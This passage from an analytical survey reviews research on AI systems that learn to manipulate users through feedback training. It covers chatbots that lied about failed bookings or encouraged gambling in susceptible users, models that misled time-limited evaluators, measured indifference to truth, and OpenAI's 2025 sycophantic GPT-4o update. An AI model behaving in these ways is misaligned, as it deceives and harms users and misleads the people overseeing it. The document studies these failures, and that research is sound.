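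But a system that changes what people want may also change what they want to want. Once converted, Bob may be glad that it happened. A developer could avoid this problem by consulting only Bob's original views, but would then risk locking them in, as with initial reward. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She may be giving in to a temptation she foresaw, or she may have reconsidered and decided that the rule was making her miserable. The two instructions alone are not enough to determine which one the assistant should follow.

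Asking people about their meta-preferences is also a form of elicitation and has the same problems. Franklin and colleagues note that people often resolve conflicts between their preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances and the framing of the issue. An app could ask "Would you like help building healthier habits?" or "May we try to change what you enjoy?" and get different answers about the same feature. A company that knew which wording would get more agreement could manipulate users into giving permission as easily as it could manipulate their ratings.

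In a footnote, Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference (a wish about one's own wishes) should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A person who vaguely feels they ought to like opera has not authorised a music service to take away the pop songs they love. Some philosophers try to settle such conflicts by asking what people would want if they were calm and fully informed. Franklin and colleagues reply that this ideal also depends on a meta-preference, since some people feel that their true preferences come out when they are emotional.

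People's views about how their opinions should be allowed to change are probably more useful to a developer than their views about which opinions they should end up with. A person can give instructions such as "don't lie to me" and "tell me when you are trying to change my mind" in advance, without predicting what they will come to believe. These instructions leave the person free to change any opinion for good reasons. People can revise the instructions too, and a system might influence the revision, but using deceit to do so would break the existing instructions.

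### Five proposed limits

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that requiring every possible self to approve would often leave a system doing nothing. They would have a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

- **Inner coherence:** the system should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
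- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end of the period, the person should not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- **Bounded influence:** the system should not move the person's preferences too far or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system should not, on average, increase the factual errors that shape what the person wants.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep the person's options open.

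They call these limits meta-preferences, a term from Franklin and colleagues, but the limits are their own moral choices rather than wishes people reported. They acknowledge that other choices are possible.

Bounded influence is the easiest to write down. At each step t, one measures the distance between the average preferences the person would have with the system and those they would have under some baseline:

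Δ(t) = distance(preferences with the system, preferences under the baseline)

The sum of Δ(t) over the whole period must stay within a budget, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a maximum. But in the simple model, Bob and Diana move between the same two positions, so any budget large enough to allow Diana's change would also allow Bob's. Reflective endorsement doesn't distinguish them either, because Kanwal and Tran measure it by the person's final preferences, and Bob is satisfied once he has been converted.

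Epistemic integrity can separate the two cases if the conspiracy theories are false and the trainer tells the truth. Inner coherence might too, if Diana values her health and the nudge brings her immediate wants into line with that. Both limits add facts that the original numbers left out, about what is true and what else the person cares about. They also correctly give the opposite result when the trainer invents a blood test and Bob reads genuine documents.

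These tests would miss some influence. Kanwal and Tran describe a video service that optimises for immediate enjoyment and shows more and more short, exciting clips, until its users have less patience for anything long. The service can do this without telling them anything false. Only the limit on the amount of influence clearly applies, and its result depends on the baseline and the budget, which Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open. For educational software, they suggest that the baseline might be a human tutor. For someone with an addiction, a baseline of no intervention would make recovery count as a large and suspicious change.

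Their model separates two sources of influence that Carroll and colleagues combine. One symbol stands for what the trained system does. Another stands for how the interaction presents information, frames options and asks for input, which designers and institutions control. If Diana's trainer nags her every hour, training may have rewarded nagging, or a product manager may have set an hourly reminder. Both may irritate her equally, but fixing the first requires the developer to change what it rewards, while fixing the second only requires changing a setting.

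## Models trained to win approval: experiments with simulated users and human evaluators

Formal models can show that a system would gain by influencing the people who rate it, but they can't show whether ordinary training leads it to do so. Two 2024 studies tested this with language models. One trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and the other had people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. Neither study asked the model to mislead anyone.

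### Four kinds of conversation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model already trained for safety. They put it in four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 opening situations written by another AI model.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
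|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Say the booking succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Asks about a disputed topic in a way that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

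A language model also played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second. They then collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

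The original model behaved well except for some lapses in action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. This surprised the researchers, because the method discovers new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies, and safety training had made the highest-scoring replies rare. A plausible explanation is that the model changed gradually, as each slightly more indulgent reply earned a slightly better rating and made an even more indulgent one more likely.

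### Two users in a hundred

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for bookings, where users can't see a hidden error, but not for therapy talk, where many people would rather hear a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two kinds of user. Susceptible users, whose profiles described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging their harmful habits, while users described as independent rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly.

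An invented example shows why so small a group can matter. Suppose susceptible users rate sound advice 4 and encouragement 9, while other users rate sound advice 8 and encouragement 2. With 2% susceptible, the average ratings are:

sound advice for everyone: 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.92

encouragement for everyone: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14

encouragement for susceptible users only: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02

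A chatbot that treats all users alike scores highest by giving sound advice, but one that can tell them apart scores slightly higher by giving the 2% unsound advice. A developer watching average satisfaction would see it rise by a tenth of a point.

With these ratings, encouragement gains 5 points with a susceptible user and loses 6 with anyone else, so the chance that a user is susceptible only has to exceed 6/11, or about 55%, for encouragement to raise the expected rating. If only 2% of users are susceptible, a clue has to be about 59 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance that far. Targeting a small minority therefore takes strong clues, and a chatbot that remembers its users has more clues.

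The chatbot can identify susceptible users from clues unrelated to gullibility. In one follow-up, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in users who liked red. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to use their later replies to tell them apart. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. These follow-ups used an even mix of users, so misidentifying them reduced the chatbot's reward less than it would have if only 2% were susceptible.

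Paid raters are harder to target this way. A model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. Raters who talk with the model before judging it lose some of that protection.

### Remedies that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy talk.

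The researchers then had a second AI model veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was best in every setting. In therapy conversations and political questions, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

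In booking assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. A traveller discovers a false confirmation at the airport, but someone who was persuaded to stay at home may never find out they were misled. The filter missed much of this even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them counted as deception.

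Standard tests also failed to detect the problem. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% of therapy users in training were susceptible, the difference disappeared, probably because the test questions contained none of the clues that set off the behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores but left the therapy behaviour largely intact, so a developer relying on the tests would have wrongly concluded that the examples had worked.

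Later work suggests these difficulties were not limited to one experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that most training remedies for manipulation have had mixed success, and warns that rewarding true statements can inadvertently reward subtler deception. AI judges also have trouble measuring influence. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), language models predicted how much conversations would change people's beliefs. Their predictions correlated only moderately with the real changes (about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 is perfect) and were systematically too small.

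### How realistic the users were

No real person took part in the training. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad answers, so the experiment shows how training on such users' feedback affects a model, but not how common such users are. Williams and colleagues argue that the 2% result makes this limitation matter less, because the problem can arise even if only a small minority of users sometimes reward bad answers.

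They admit that the action advice scenario was unrealistic. Simulated users who took the risky action had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly, whereas a real person who takes up gambling may soon regret it. The booking tool also failed every time. The main model was small, with 8 billion parameters, although Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion developed the same problems. Most conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce more harm, so the experiment did not test the slow influence that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

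*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) offers some evidence on whether lessons from simulated audiences apply to people. El and Zou trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, using the versions that a majority of 20 simulated readers preferred. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, which covered two training methods and five kinds of such content.

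The largest increase El and Zou report, 189%, was from a low base. Social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of one model's output, while the other model's fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same method. People shown pairs of sales pitches chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, so training on simulated readers made the writing more appealing to real ones. But misrepresentation in that model's pitches had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%, which is far too little to explain most of the advantage, so much of what the model learned may have been ordinary good salesmanship.

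### Evaluators with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on people directly. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote short computer programs. Both tasks have answer keys, so the researchers could compare what people approved with what was correct.

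The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each using a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's preferences between general chatbot replies, and the other on judgments of arguments about the same kind of question. When the task was to write programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who typically ran only two or three simple tests of their own.

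The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They did not know whether the model had written an answer before or after training. Correct judgments on the reading questions earned $3 and incorrect ones $1.50.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
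|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments on the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but the evaluators approved more answers, including many more of the wrong ones. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 per row, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. Laziness cannot explain it either, since the evaluators spent about as long on the answers as before, or slightly longer.

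The reading task was very hard even before training. Evaluators misjudged about two in five answers, and guessing would have misjudged half. In the second row, errors rose by much more than approval did. If correctness stayed roughly constant, evaluators must also have rejected more of the right answers, which suggests that training made both right and wrong answers harder to judge.

Wen and colleagues then trained models with rewards only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved. Approval rose slightly or fell, and the share of wrong answers that people approved increased much less than in the main experiment. On the reading questions, the model was not rewarded for arguing well, and its arguments often left people unsure. The training method alone therefore did not make the models misleading; the result depended on what the reward measured.

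### A dispute over the missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that faults in the setup probably caused much of the effect. Micah Carroll had also worked on the simulated-user study. The three accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strongly that incentive affects models trained with ordinary RLHF.

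Chandna and colleagues object mainly to the reading questions. During training, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could not tell whether an answer was right. The model being trained usually saw only about the first tenth of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check these shortened passages, it found that 86 to 88% lacked enough information to answer the question. In their rerun of the original training, the model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question, and argued for it.

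They then repeated the version based on general chat preferences, using a newer model that could reason before answering. Both this model and the reward model had access to the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy barely rose above chance. They tested only this version and did not repeat the human evaluations.

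*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an earlier posting of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters often have no time to check a long source. They add that popular training software commonly shortens texts. The first point is fair, but the 2024 paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention the missing passages. The result for programs looks more reliable. The training also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

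The human results are still evidence that people approved more wrong answers after this training, but the critique changes how far they apply to other systems. Both the run on the answer key and the corrected run suggest that training improves accuracy when the reward can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When it can't, the main thing left to improve is how convincing the argument is. A rater with three minutes to assess a very long document may be close to the second situation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also looks for the cause in the feedback, and sets out conditions under which preference data skew the reward and the skew changes a system's behaviour.

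### Knowing the answer and not reporting it

A model might mislead people because training has confused it about the facts. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated shopping assistant. A customer asks whether the cheapest product has some feature, and the assistant's information shows that it does, shows that it doesn't, or doesn't settle the question. The table shows how often the assistant said the product had the feature.

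| What the assistant's information showed | Before training for user satisfaction | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To estimate what the model "believed", the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave each answer. They then compared these beliefs with its claims to customers:

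indifference to truth = 1 − |correlation between beliefs and claims|

A score near 0 means that the model's claims depend closely on its beliefs, and a score near 1 means that they hardly do. A consistent liar would also score near 0, because their claims are always the opposite of their beliefs. After training, the model's claims depended much less on its beliefs, but its beliefs had not become less accurate to the same extent. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly stopped reporting the truth rather than lost track of it.

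The setup favoured this result. The researchers trained for immediate satisfaction and chose the cheapest product because an honest "no" would disappoint customers most. Still, the finding closely matches Klenk's idea of manipulation as indifference to whether an influence reveals reasons, and it quantifies that indifference.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Whether any of these models manipulated anyone depends partly on how manipulation is defined. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features that definitions draw on.

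**Incentive** is the easiest to establish. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can check for one by drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the system's action, through the person, to the reward. All the models trained on approval had such a path. But an incentive alone proves little, because training may never find the behaviour that would raise the reward.

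Under the paper's definition, a system has intent only if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. Without intent, the definition of manipulation would include accidents, such as a harmful reply that a system produces once while trying things at random. Including intent requires a way to measure it, and researchers have not agreed on one.

**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The paper argues that manipulation probably requires it, because influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. Janice's father is a problem for this view, because his guilt trip was open and unwelcome but left her free to travel.

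**Harm** depends on what would have happened otherwise and on which changes we judge to be bad. A program that orders maths exercises, for example, is supposed to change what students believe. Harm is also distinct from the attempt to influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which ran experiments in the US, the UK and India, measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. How often the model used these tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed.

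### Whether a model without intentions can manipulate

The chatbot in the booking setting had an incentive, hid the error and left users worse off, so only its intent is in doubt. Williams and colleagues looked for evidence of intent by having a therapy chatbot write out its reasoning privately before replying. In one case it wrote that it needed to validate a user's beliefs to keep him coming back. Far more often it justified encouraging a harmful habit as good for the user. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who build arguments for what they already want to do. They draw no firm conclusion about intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its reply.

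The experiment with favourite colours is a reason for caution about saying that a chatbot picks out its victims. A chatbot that encourages gambling in people who like red may have learned only that certain words go with certain rewards, which it could do without any idea of what makes a person vulnerable. Liang and colleagues argue, however, that one can speak of a system's "effective intent", meaning the outcomes it prioritises, without settling whether it has a mind.

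Klenk appeals to function instead of intention, which suggests a more workable test. If misleading behaviour persists because it wins approval, it should largely disappear when approval is no longer rewarded. Wen and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained on the answer key instead of approval, and found that the wrong answers people accepted increased much less.

By that standard, it is reasonable to call the booking chatbot manipulative even if it had no intentions. The label fits the question-answering model less clearly, because the missing passages left it with little else to learn. Either way, Carroll and colleagues insist that designers are responsible for their systems even when the behaviour is unexpected. Since 2024, developers have had less excuse for failing to anticipate it.

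### Learned influence and a reworded question

The booking chatbot clearly fails on transparency, because its users could not see that the booking had failed or easily find out. Susceptible therapy users saw only their own conversations, so they could not know that other people got better advice. Wen's evaluators were better placed, because they knew that any answer might be wrong and had the passage in front of them. But nobody could have warned them how training had changed the answers, since the researchers discovered this only by comparing people's judgments with an answer key. By contrast, a designer who rewords a question knows the new wording and can tell raters about it.

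The influence was also hard to resist. Evaluators approved most of the wrong answers to reading questions, even though they could double their pay by being right. Reversing the influence is harder still, because each round of training on user feedback uses ratings that the previous round has already influenced. A reworded question may sway 7 raters in 100, but its wording stays fixed unless someone changes it. Training can come to sway more raters over time and find a separate approach for the most suggestible, without anybody deciding that it should.

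The reasons test separates the cases most clearly. The delivery game's question about "better decision-making" at least pointed people to a relevant reason. Telling a traveller that a failed booking has gone through gives them no reason to be satisfied with the service, and neither does agreeing with their politics. The arguments for wrong answers are harder to classify because they had the form of reasons, and some may have contained good points. But if a model would have argued equally well for the other answer, its argument does little to help a person judge which is right.

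A designer can still behave worse than a trained system, because a company that rigs a question does so deliberately. The two kinds of influence also interact, since the question raters answer determines what training rewards. Asking users whether a reply was accurate, instead of whether they liked it, could reduce the reward for flattery, but only if they can judge accuracy.

Asking a question both ways can reveal the effect of its wording, but to detect influence the system has learned, a developer needs to compare ratings with something the system cannot affect, such as an answer key or the airline's record of bookings. Therapy has no answer key, so a developer could instead ask users some weeks later whether the advice had helped, but users the chatbot had won over might still be grateful for it.

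## The 2025 ChatGPT update trained partly on user ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users. Part of the training signal came from real people pressing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, unlike in the experiments with simulated users.

### From release to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two accounts, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the updated model had encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive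 plans.

In its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the longer one, it wrote that the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

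OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how new the use of thumbs ratings was. In the first, OpenAI says it already used them to teach its models, but in the second it calls them an addition. Both could be true if earlier models learned from ratings in some other way.

An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose someone asks about a poor business idea. The main reward signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the signal based on thumbs ratings gives them 4 and 9. The total depends on how much weight the ratings get:

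| Weight on thumbs ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 15% | 7.4 | 6.45 |
| 30% | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Two changes that each added 15 points of weight would pass if OpenAI tested them separately, but together they would give the flattering answer the higher reward. OpenAI has not published the real weights. It calls its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither account mentions retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappeared.

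### Why the checks did not stop it

OpenAI had checked the combined model before releasing it. The results of its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers on the staff thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

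The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it relied on thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and how much people used ChatGPT. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether it has become more useful or only more flattering.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that the winning version, known internally as HH, also made people more likely to come back each day. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. If they are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than it has admitted.

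People complained as soon as everyone had the update. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so the typical user may have continued to like the new version. Flattery that is pleasant at first may also become grating after many replies, which a rating of a single reply can't capture.

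### How people rate conversations that may harm them

OpenAI gave no figures for how users had rated the update. Evidence on a larger scale comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really theirs, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment.

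The researchers took 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of disempowerment. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

These ratings mostly measure potential, because a transcript rarely shows what somebody did next. But some people returned to the conversation and wrote, for example, that they had sent a message Claude drafted and instantly regretted it. To find out whether people approved, Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The table combines the two samples, and the rates of severe potential come from Anthropic's summary.

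| Kind of disempowerment | Severe potential | Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Approval where there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare overall, but about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment. False beliefs came most often from the AI sycophantically agreeing with what the user already thought, and rarely from the AI inventing things outright.

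The last two columns compare different conversations, so they do not show the same people changing their minds. Regret was often one of the signs that a harmful action had happened, so lower approval in those cases is partly a matter of definition. It is more worrying that people who had adopted a false belief and seemed to be acting on it still approved of the conversation, much as Bob approved once he had become a conspiracy theorist.

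The study can't show that disempowerment caused the higher ratings. Users who rate conversations may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better reply. But the pattern held across topics, so it doesn't arise just because people rate personal conversations more warmly than technical ones.

Developers don't have to train on raw clicks. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the ones the reward model scored highest. Selecting more strongly barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model didn't favour such replies, which users seemed to like, but it gave little protection against them.

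### How much agreement people like

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on AI advice about conflicts with other people. Participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, whether they were judging hypothetical cases or talking to the AI themselves. The sycophantic answers also made people surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

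People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them less. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Quality ratings rose as replies went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell once replies became sycophantic. People found the affirming replies, which still offered some balance, the warmest.

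Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested one AI model with instructions to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic, and with no special instructions. When a simulated user kept challenging its answers, the model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to be strongly sycophantic.

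About 400 people then each used one of the four versions, either to discuss policies such as a four-day working week or to get feedback on emails they had written. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. With about 50 people using each version in each study, the researchers could have missed small differences. Participants' tasks were about opinions and style, so they weren't rating the wrong answers from the accuracy test.

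The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test, so it may have been close to the level of agreement that people like best. If so, ratings could do harm without making a model absurdly flattering, because users would rate any franker version lower. The April update evidently went past the level people like. Perhaps a reward model trained on mild cases, where agreement wins approval, keeps rewarding agreement after people have stopped liking it.

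### What developers have changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company reported that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It did not explain the change or say whether thumbs ratings still produced a reward.

OpenAI was clearer about how it would change its releases. It added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B results look good. *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian press report from PCWPlus, gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. Sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% in targeted tests, and early measurements of real use showed a fall of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

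The commercial incentive remains. OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, on the grounds that people return to a useful product, though they may also return to one that flatters them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

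Anthropic has described a different use for the same buttons. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Sycophancy was twice as common when people pushed back against Claude's answer. Anthropic's researchers wrote artificial conversations with the same kinds of pushback, had Claude produce two replies to each, and had another copy of Claude grade the replies by Anthropic's written principles rather than by the user's approval.

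They then tested the new model on conversations that people had shared through the thumbs buttons. They chose conversations in which older models had been sycophantic and had the new model continue from the middle, as if it had written the earlier replies. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, though other changes between the two models may have contributed. In this method, a thumbs-up helps to locate a problem and isn't treated as proof of a good answer. The drawback is that the company's standard replaces the user's, as it does when paid raters follow prescriptive guidelines.

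Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, are trying to learn more from users' judgments rather than rely on them less. Their prototype collects the values behind people's preferences between replies on contested subjects and turns them into scoring criteria that others can inspect. A developer could use this record to tell whether someone liked an answer because it was accurate or because it took their side.

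### Knowing, undoing and having reasons

Anyone who reads OpenAI's first account can learn that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings help train its models. Bovens would call this type transparency, meaning openness about a method in general. But users had no way of knowing that the April update gave their ratings a new role. OpenAI admits that it did not proactively announce the update, which it expected to be subtle, and that its release notes explained too little. On release day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted only that the company had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Someone who clicked to thank the chatbot for one reply could not have foreseen how that rating might affect replies to everyone else.

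Users also had little power to undo the effect. They could give ChatGPT custom instructions to be more critical, but this changed only their own conversations, and taking back a thumbs-up would not have retrained the model. OpenAI could reverse the update because it had kept an older version, but this only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI chose it to avoid losing that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

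It is harder to judge whether users had reasons for liking the model, because they can click a thumbs-up button without being asked a specific question. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

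People can reasonably want more of a conversation that makes them feel understood, but that feeling is poor evidence that the advice was sound. A developer who treats user ratings as a measure of helpfulness confuses wanting more of a conversation with getting good advice from it.

### Liking agreement as a real preference

Perhaps some people simply like agreeable answers, and developers should respect that. The participants in the last experiment had tried the alternatives before choosing. Anthropic stresses that the people in its study asked Claude what to do and usually accepted the answer with little resistance, so they were not passive victims. Sharma and colleagues allow that their results could reflect a lasting human desire to defer. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in the quality of the finished emails between the four versions, so agreeable help did not visibly harm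 the writers.

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, an interview from that time, Turley said he was surprised by how attached people were. He said it was a miss not to keep GPT-4o available and promised to restore it for ChatGPT Plus subscribers.

Much of this argument is sound. Someone who wants sympathy after a terrible day is not making a mistake, and a company that insists on giving them criticism is being paternalistic. Some of users' attachment to GPT-4o came from using it, but people become attached to their friends in the same way.

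The argument is weaker as a defence of training on clicks. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. A person can want both comfort and truth, but they feel comfort at once and may not be able to tell a false answer from a true one, so they will tend to click on the comforting answer. Praise also usually pleases people because they think it is sincere. Someone who enjoys hearing that their business plan is brilliant would probably enjoy it much less if they knew that the chatbot praised every plan, so their approval depends partly on a mistake.

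By late 2025, ChatGPT's users could pick a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". A person who picks "friendly" knows what they have asked for, can change it back, and is choosing only for themselves, not setting the default for hundreds of millions of people. This respects their preference better than rewarding the model for thumbs-up clicks does, provided that the friendly setting changes only the chatbot's manner and not what it presents as true.

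## Legal bans and developers' own rules on manipulation

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update voluntarily, but Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative and deceptive AI systems since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban. They are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final word. The ban applies only if four conditions hold together:

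- A company places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
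- The result causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The earlier cases of the reworded rating question and the therapy chatbot help test these conditions. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits, such as gambling, in the few users who rewarded it for doing so.

### Which systems and techniques count

The reworded question probably falls outside the ban because a person wrote it, and the ban covers only techniques that an AI system uses. The ban might apply if the developer had an AI system generate hundreds of wordings and keep the one that changed raters' answers the most.

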